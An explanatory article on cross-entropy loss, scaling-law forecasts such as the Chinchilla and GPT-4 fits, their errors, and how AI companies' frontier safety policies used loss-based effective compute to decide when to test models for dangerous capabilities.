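# Forecasts of Training Loss and the AI Safety Commitments Built on Them

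## Training loss, scaling and frontier safety policies

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text. Its training loss measures how far off those predictions are. Researchers can often forecast the loss of a very large model from much smaller and cheaper training runs, and from 2023 some AI companies used this regularity in their safety rules. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, each time a measure tied to loss had grown by a fixed factor. By 2026 they had rewritten or replaced most of those rules. Their testing promise relied on several assumptions about what researchers can infer from loss, some much better supported than others.

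### Cross-entropy loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early systematic study of scaling, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty depends only on p, the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. It equals −ln(p), the negative of the natural logarithm of p, and is measured in nats.

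A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats on that token. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, to 4.61 when the right token gets a probability of 0.01. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 vocabulary entries would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

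Cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over many tokens. If a model gives the two tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is (1.39 + 0.69) / 2, or 1.04 nats, the same as if it had given each a probability of about 0.35. Because the penalties are logarithmic, differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability. A drop of 0.1 nats means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.1 times as high as before, whatever the starting point.

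No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text. "The capital of France is" has almost only one plausible continuation, but "my favourite colour is" has a dozen, and even a perfect predictor would have to split its probability among them. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the lowest possible loss as that of an ideal model, which should equal the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of the text. In a fitted formula, this lowest loss is called the irreducible loss, because no amount of compute would remove it.

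A loss figure means little by itself. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is divided into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning. Two companies with different vocabularies cannot directly compare their losses in nats per token. Loss is most useful for comparisons within one company, on one fixed sample of text.

### Training loss and held-out loss

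During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its output), to lower the loss on the current batch of text. In Kaplan and colleagues' default setting, a batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a run lasted 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens in total. The dataset had only about 23 billion tokens, so a full run went over the same text almost six times. A model can start to memorise text repeated this often, and its loss on that text then makes it look better than it is.

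Held-out loss avoids the problem because it is the same average, computed on text the model never saw in training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this purpose. They also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, and found that it fell as loss on the original kind of text fell, with a nearly constant gap between the two. This is decent evidence that falling loss reflects more than familiarity with one dataset.

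If a run goes through its data only once, every batch is new to the model, so training loss is nearly the same as held-out loss on similar text. People in the field therefore often call both "training loss". The best-known forecast uses held-out loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the GPT-4 model's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set.

### Pretraining and post-training

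Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. GPT-4 went through both stages, and its post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

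The loss forecasts relevant here are for pretraining, so it matters how much of a model's ability comes from that stage. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exams, found that the two versions did equally well on average, and concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. For models of that generation, then, pretraining loss at least measured progress in the stage that produced most of their measured ability. Since then, developers have drawn a growing share of their gains from post-training and from extra computation while a model is answering, which pretraining loss does not measure.

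### Training compute and power laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it from the structure of the model. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. The total is six operations per parameter for every token, and over a whole run:

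training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 38 years for this, which is why developers divide the work among thousands of chips. The rule omits some smaller amounts of computation, including one that grows with the length of text the model can process at once. It also doesn't determine how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between model size and number of tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* treats this choice as an optimisation problem, since some divisions give a lower loss than others.

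Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute, as long as neither of the other two is in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given number always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. In their experiments, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At that rate, ten doublings, which make a model roughly a thousand times as large, would reduce the loss only to about 0.6 of its starting value.

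The same relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling of model size moves a point a fixed distance to the right and, because it multiplies the loss by 0.95, another fixed distance down, so the points lie on a line. On ordinary axes they would form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, which is harder to extend by eye than a straight line.

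*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that once the formula includes a floor, only the loss above the floor makes a straight line. The slope can also differ between experimental regimes, so the work treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

### What a frontier safety policy contains

A frontier safety policy sets out when a developer will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do with the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

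The typical policy starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to severe harm. The company then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a system would have to be able to do to make that path possible. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company tests whether a model is near the threshold, and if it is, the company must either have stronger safeguards in place or stop.

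Anthropic's chief executive presented this logic to governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain as an "if-then" structure. If a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train more powerful models until certain safeguards exist (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). All twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describe deployment safeguards, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

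The tests are meant to measure what a determined person could do with a model. Testers may remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, give it tools and fine-tune it on the task. These practices are known as elicitation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and evaluated it on a public benchmark of laboratory biology. Anthropic (2023) conceded in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a generative model can do. A reassuring result therefore shows only that competent people looked for the ability and did not find it.

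Safeguards come in two kinds because harm can come about in two ways. Users may misuse a released model, and companies address that with filters, monitoring and access restrictions. But a model can also be dangerous while it is still on the company's own servers, since a thief who copies its weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore required certain security measures before it would train a model past the relevant threshold, and said it aimed to "avoid ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle". This is much more demanding than never releasing such a model. A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, but that test may come too late to meet Anthropic's aim because the model has already been trained.

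### Why the policies need warning

In 2023, Anthropic listed the difficulties of stopping a training run at a threshold. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so the next model may be much stronger than the last. Pausing to evaluate a partly trained model takes effort. Serious tests are slow, partly because they probably require fine-tuning, and training continues while they run.

The safeguards take even longer to prepare. Anthropic expected its next level of protection, including security strong enough to keep criminal groups from stealing the weights, to take "substantial effort, investment, and planning". Later levels might depend on research breakthroughs. Amodei told the summit that the company's teams, including security and testing, had had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. A company that learned of a dangerous ability on the day it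 appeared would already have the model it had promised not to train, and might need many months to protect it.

To get early warning, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the real threshold and chose to repeat them often enough that a model could not advance far between tests. A calendar schedule alone could not limit these advances, because a single training run may use many times the compute of the run before it. Anthropic therefore measured them mainly in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute that a fixed baseline recipe would need to match a model's performance. It gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute, so loss entered the safety rules as a way to decide when the next test was due.

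### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

A developer that can forecast a model's loss may still be unable to forecast what the model can do. Loss forecasts have strong support in some well-known cases. OpenAI, for example, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a thousandth of its compute. But the GPT-4 Technical Report also warns that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

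*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) makes this contrast its central thesis. The paper accepts that lower loss goes with better performance on average across many tasks, but argues that performance on a single task can behave quite differently. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than any given day.

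A model's ability can jump while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.8. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.4 nats, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0000044 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve. An ability that matters greatly to a safety team may affect a similarly small share of tokens.

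No forecast would solve a further problem. Ganguli and colleagues argue that a developer may be unaware of many abilities of a model it has already trained, because they appear only when someone supplies the right input. For example, a game company fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with suitable prompts.

Amodei and others at Anthropic wrote the 2022 paper, so the company tied its tests to loss knowing that loss could not be used to predict when a particular skill would appear. Amodei said as much at the summit, where he compared AI progress to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power. This was largely consistent, because the policy used loss to decide when to test and relied on the tests to find out what the model could do. Such a schedule doesn't require a forecast of abilities,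 but it works only if no dangerous ability can grow from below the alarm level to beyond the threshold between one test and the next. Even a precise trend in loss does not establish that this condition holds.

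## Forecasting the loss of a large training run

To forecast the loss of a large model, a developer first trains a series of small models by the same method and records the size, data and final loss of each run. The developer then fits a formula to these results and enters the planned size of the large run to get a predicted loss. Only training the large model can show whether the prediction was right. The calculation takes seconds, but it is hard to choose the formula, train the small models well, and keep the large run similar enough to them.

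### The first scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu carried out an early version of this procedure in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took portions of a training set, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that performed best on each. They scored every model on the same held-out data. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, the error followed a power law in the amount of data. For models that predict the next word, doubling the data reduced the loss by about 4%. Better architectures lowered the error at every data size but did not change the power law's exponent.

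Hestness and colleagues measured much shallower slopes than existing theory implied, and could not explain them. Eight years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. There is therefore no accepted theory of how far a scaling law holds beyond the experiments it was fitted to.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to model size and compute. Their three power laws are:

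L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. C is compute, split optimally between model size and data, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (one day at a thousand trillion operations per second). With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all later studies that fitted a formula of this kind found an exponent of about 0.05.

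None of these formulas has a floor, so each implies that enough compute, data or parameters would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data. Leaving out the floor can cause large errors in long extrapolations. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to small models from Pythia, an open family of language models, and used them to predict the loss of larger ones on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 5.9% on the standard Pythia models and to 10% on versions trained on data with duplicates removed, where it had also been 22%.

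### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that most later work starts from includes a floor and treats model size and data together. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They proposed:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss that the best possible model with only N parameters would have compared with the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, since a real run stops before it reaches that best possible model. Both A/N^a and B/D^b shrink towards zero as the run grows, while E stays constant.

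Fitting the formula means finding the five constants that bring its predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses and used a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors, so that a few unusual runs would not dominate the fit. This kind of search can stop at constants that are not the best ones, so they ran it from thousands of starting points and kept the best result: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

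"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" mainly addressed how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was the test of this conclusion. It used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. This was good evidence for the advice on dividing compute, but it did not test how accurately the paper's formula predicts loss.

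### A worked extrapolation

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to most of the same runs and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take a small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. This run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the formula gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 nats.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which needs 10,000 times as much compute, the result is

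1.817 + 0.072 + 0.066 = 1.955 nats.

The forecast is thus that the loss will fall by 0.575 nats. The floor makes up about 93% of the remaining loss, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that no run can measure directly.

Two formulas can give almost the same loss for a small training run and still differ substantially for a much larger one. With Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded constants, the predicted loss for the small model is 2.531 nats, almost exactly the same as with the refitted formula. For the large model, at 10,000 times the compute, their constants give 1.897 nats, which is 0.058 lower than the refitted formula gives. That difference is larger than the 0.046 nat reduction the refitted formula gives for a further tenfold increase in compute.

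### Errors in the fit

The two sets of constants differ because the original fit contained mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They left out five runs that had very little data for their model size. The published formula fitted the remaining 240 badly.

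Part of the trouble was that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The other mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. The resulting numbers were so small that the search stopped before it found the best constants. The mistake also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs the best model size, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed the error.

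This had gone unnoticed in one of the best-known papers in the field, and other papers are often harder to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied analysis code. Most of the papers did not test their law in any meaningful way. When Li and colleagues refitted laws, the answer sometimes changed depending on where they started the search or whether they counted vocabulary parameters in model size. In the second case, the resulting laws differed more at larger scales.

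Many of these disputes concern the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which has little effect on a loss forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. But by the refitted formula, training the large model of the worked example at 70 tokens per parameter, with the same compute, would raise its loss by only 0.004 nats. Researchers can therefore disagree widely about the best ratio and still forecast similar losses for the same amount of compute. An error in the floor changes the forecast much more.

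### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast made in advance is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Trying out many settings on a run of that size was not feasible, so the company developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale and used the forecast to check that they did. It trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

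where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, so that loss falls as compute grows. (The looser limit of 1/1,000, which OpenAI also mentions, applies to a separate forecast of coding performance.) OpenAI measured compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, which makes the forecast for GPT-4 simply a + c.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results from it. It measured loss on its internal code, and chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures. OpenAI reports that its fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and the GPT-4 point lies on that curve in the published chart.

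OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data composition and details of the training method. The report also gives no values for a, b and c and no figure for the error. Outsiders can't repeat the fit or tell whether the company's earlier forecasts missed. Still, the extrapolation covers four orders of magnitude, far more than in most published tests. Its success is convincing evidence that a careful developer can make such a forecast, but a single published success can't show how often such forecasts would fail.

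### Keeping the large run comparable

OpenAI's claim about power laws applies to "properly-trained" models, and the company trained its small models with the same methods as the large one. Both conditions matter because a fitted curve describes one way of training on one kind of data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that changing the data or the optimisation can change the curve.

The floor is especially sensitive to the data. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on a collection of code and 0.675 on a collection of books, because code is more predictable. If a developer added more code to both the training data and the test text, the measured loss would fall even if the model learned nothing more. The other constants can change too. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the Chinchilla formula for C4, a large set of web pages, and obtained an irreducible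 loss of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.35 for both model size and data. One remedy is to include the data mixture in the formula, as *InfoLaw* (2026) does. It uses data quality and the amount of repetition to predict the loss for mixtures that were not part of the fit.

The data term in the Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, but a model learns less from reading a page for the tenth time than from reading a new one. Developers who run short of good text have to repeat some of it, and a formula fitted to small runs on fresh data will then predict too low a loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law that accounts for repetition to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. It then tested the law on models 2 to 20 times as large as any in the fit, some of which went over their data 64 times.

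Poor tuning of the small runs can change the slope of the fitted curve. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, and its best value changes with model size. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best value was 0.004 for models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for models with a billion. When they used one value for every size, the fitted laws changed dramatically. If only the small models are badly tuned, the curve falls too steeply and the forecast loss is too low. *ArchSpace* (2026) tries to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of scale. It first fits the lowest loss attainable at each scale, then adds a term for the extra loss caused by a learning rate or batch size away from its best value.

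A large run can also go wrong in ways that no small run did. A learning rate that is too high makes training overshoot and oscillate, and Hestness and colleagues saw badly configured models do no better than guessing even with plenty of data. They suggested treating departures from the power law as a sign of such problems. When the loss of their language models began to rise above the power law on larger datasets, they increased the batch sizes and learning rates and closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates the evidence for scaling laws, because a developer who treats every miss as a fault and tunes until the model fits the forecast is helping to make the forecast correct.

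### The learning rate and the shape of the loss curve

Within a single run, loss doesn't follow a simple power law. Developers usually start with a high learning rate and lower it later, and the loss drops quickly as they do. This happens because each batch is a small random sample of text, so each step moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. At a high learning rate, the random movements are large enough to keep the loss higher, and lowering the rate shrinks them.

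*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a conjecture that the loss is shaped like a deep valley with a river at the bottom. In this picture, a model with a high learning rate moves quickly downstream but bounces between the valley walls. Lowering the rate lets it settle towards the river, so the loss falls fast even though the model makes little further progress downstream. In one experiment, Luo, Wen and colleagues held the rate steady for 8,000 steps and then cut it to less than a third. After adjusting for the smaller steps, the reduction in loss relative to a run that kept the high rate grew gradually to around 0.09 nats and then levelled off.

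The loss measured halfway through a run is a misleading estimate of the final loss of a run half as long, because the model has not yet had most of the benefit of lowering the learning rate. Using such measurements probably affected the early scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would increase each about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for every model. Partway through those runs, the loss was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Li and colleagues describe later work that found other causes as well, including differences in how the two teams counted parameters.

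Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the planned number of training tokens, and found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly harmed the result. A developer who follows this rule can compare finished runs safely, but has to fix the length of training in advance and learns little from a run that stops early.

Luo and colleagues developed a formula that predicts the loss at every step t for a given schedule:

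L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^−α − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of all the learning rates so far. It replaces the number of steps as the measure of progress, since a step at half the learning rate moves the model about half as far. R(t) is the extra reduction in loss from lowering the rate. Each cut contributes an amount proportional to its size, and that contribution builds up gradually. The full formula has seven constants, but three runs were enough to fit them because the fit uses every point on each loss curve, not just the last.

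They tested it on models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. They fitted the formula to the three runs at each size, then predicted the loss curves for schedules of other shapes and for runs three times as long. The average error was between 0.004 and 0.005 nats, much smaller than the effect of the learning rate. The formula has no term for model size, so it needs a new fit for each size. A developer can use it to predict how a longer run or a different schedule would change a given model's loss, but not what loss a larger model would reach.

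*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compared the loss curves of models of different sizes. After each curve was rescaled so that compute and loss both equalled 1 at the end of training, the curves lined up. When the learning rate fell during training, they differed by less than repeated runs of one model with different random starting points. The curves stopped matching when the training settings did not scale properly with model size, so a developer could use a mismatch to detect problems partway through a large run. The developer would have to rescale the curve using a forecast of the final loss, because the actual value is still unknown at that stage.

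The rules for adjusting a schedule may also depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), runs with a basic optimiser had nearly the same loss curves when they had the same ratio of batch size to learning rate. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the curves lined up when runs had the same ratio of batch size to the square of the learning rate. A developer who changes optimiser between the small runs and the large one can't assume the old rule for scaling up the settings still holds.

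### Distance and bends in the curve

Even a well-run series of small models leaves some uncertainty in the constants, and its effect grows the further the forecast extrapolates. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each exponent at about 0.02. An error of that size in the model-size exponent changes the predicted model-size term by about 10% for a model 100 times as large, and by about 20% for one 10,000 times as large. The floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and any error in it shifts the forecast by the same amount unless errors in the other constants offset it.

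These margins assume that the formula has the right shape, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it might not. When they fitted straight lines separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the lines had different slopes. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise notes that the fitted law depends on which runs and what range of compute the researcher chooses.

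In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula that joins several power-law segments with smooth bends, so it can describe a trend that steepens or flattens partway. The extra flexibility helps when the data already extend to a bend. If all the small runs lie before the bend, many different bends fit them equally well, and the developer can't use the formula to predict which one will occur.

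A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the largest of its small runs out of the fit and predicting their losses before forecasting the large run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends this, along with repeating runs from different random starting points and checking whether the errors drift in one direction as scale increases. These checks can expose a bend within the tested range. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a law can be trusted beyond that range. Only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters.

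### Measured accuracy

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report how far their predictions missed. *Predict before you train* (2026) comes closest to OpenAI's procedure, although its models learn from particle-physics data rather than text. It fitted its formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and only then trained five test models, the largest with 113 times that compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used the existing Chinchilla runs, fitting those with up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the loss of the larger ones.

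| Study | Runs used for the fit | Runs predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Three runs at each model size | New schedules, up to three times as long | 0.12–0.19% on average, 0.7% at worst |
| *InfoLaw* | Smaller models, other data mixtures | New mixtures and models up to 7 billion parameters | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at worst |
| *Predict before you train* | Up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Five later models, up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |
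| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 221 runs, up to 4 billion parameters | 23 larger runs | 0.79% or 1.34% on average, depending on the formula |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 and 30 million parameters | 60 to 600 million parameters, with repeated data | About 8% (root mean square) |

Errors of around 1% or less are thus common when the large run closely resembles the small ones. Some of these figures make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. *InfoLaw*'s average includes new data mixtures at familiar model sizes as well as larger models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* left out runs whose loss turned out to be above 3.15 nats, which a real forecaster could not do in advance. The 8% error with repeated data is much larger, about 0.2 nats at a loss of 2.5. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* calls this a clean transfer across scales. That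 seems generous, although the law's error was already about 5% on the runs used to fit it.

Forecasts can also be biased in one direction. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the Chinchilla formula overestimated the loss of the largest models tested, which had about a billion parameters. A neural network trained to correct the formula's predictions also tended to overestimate the loss.

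Expressing error as a percentage of total loss also makes forecasts look better than they are, because most of the total is floor. In the worked example, a 1% error is about 0.02 nats, which is 14% of the loss above the floor and, by the refitted formula, corresponds to at least a doubling of compute. Such an error would hardly matter to a developer deciding whether a large run is worth the money, but it matters much more if the developer wants to use loss to measure compute. The language models in the table are also small by current standards, with at most about 16 billion parameters, and OpenAI published no error figure for GPT-4.

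## Effective compute: loss turned into a unit of progress

A loss forecast predicts loss from a planned amount of compute. Effective compute is calculated in reverse, by using the baseline recipe's curve to convert a measured loss into the amount of compute that recipe would need to reach it.

A safety team has good reason to want such a unit. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly if one has a better architecture or cleaner data, but a rule based only on operations would treat them the same. Loss is awkward too, because a drop of 0.04 nats is a much bigger step for a strong model than for a weak one.

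### The definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It gave one example of how to track this, "cross-entropy loss on a test set". That measure fits the definition badly, because better fine-tuning counts towards effective compute but doesn't necessarily lower a model's loss on ordinary text. The policy didn't specify a test set, baseline recipe or formula.

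Anthropic changed the definition in later versions. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as a pretrained model's improvement on relevant tasks equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science datasets. It put fine-tuning and other elicitation under a separate time-based rule because it had no metric for them. It also called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

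The baseline also changed. The 2023 wording implies that the baseline is a training recipe fixed at some point in the past. Under version 2.2, the company checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that received a comprehensive assessment, so that earlier model is presumably the baseline.

Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic included post-training in effective compute, although the policy's definition covers only pretrained models. One threshold for automated AI research is reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it would in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put average growth at 35x a year by multiplying 4.2x for physical compute, 2.8x for better algorithms and 3x for post-training. The post-training figure is an informal estimate.

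Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) describes effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. It gives no formula, but roughly equates a 6x increase in effective compute with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That agrees with the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which would make a model trained with 6x the compute about 2.45 times as large (the square root of 6). The conversion holds only if the whole increase comes from compute, because a better algorithm could deliver the same 6x with no change in model size.

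The main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the term "effective compute" without defining it. OpenAI promised to run its tests after a large enough increase in effective compute or a "major algorithmic breakthrough". By Anthropic's or Google's definition, a breakthrough that made pretraining more efficient would already raise effective compute. OpenAI either used the term more narrowly or wanted a second trigger in case the first missed something, but it's unclear from the text which.

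Outside the safety policies, "effective compute" can describe a whole industry's resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. That figure can inform a forecast of AI progress, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular model has advanced far enough to need testing.

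### From a loss to an amount of compute

None of the three companies published its calculation, but the definitions imply one:

1. Train a series of models with the baseline recipe and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Measure the new model's loss on the same held-out text.
3. Find the point on the baseline curve with that loss, and read off its compute.
4. Divide this by the effective compute of the earlier model used for comparison.

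The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data, so it has to be reduced to a function of compute alone. For a given budget, the best split between parameters and tokens is the one at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the best model size then grows as compute to the power b/(a + b), where a and b are the exponents for model size and data. Putting that into A/N^a, and doing the same for the data term, shows that both shrink at the same rate. The formula becomes

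L(C) = E + k × C^(−g), where g = ab/(a + b)

Here k is a constant that depends on the recipe. The loss above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss, and only this part depends on compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents give g = 0.154, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.178. Quadrupling compute therefore removes about 19% of the reducible loss under the original fit and about 22% under the refit.

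Suppose a company trained its last fully tested model with the baseline recipe and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The refitted formula gives that model a loss of 2.017 nats, 0.200 above the floor of 1.817. The company then improves its recipe, trains a new model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and measures a loss of 1.973 nats on the same text. The reducible loss has fallen by 22%, from 0.200 to 0.156, and the baseline recipe would have needed about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to match it. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 4. The extra operations and the better recipe each account for a factor of 2.

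### How errors in loss become errors in compute

In the example, the tested model and one with four times its effective compute differ in loss by only 0.044 nats. If the company had measured 1.983 nats instead of 1.973, it would have calculated a 2.8x increase in effective compute, and at 1.963 nats it would have calculated 5.8x.

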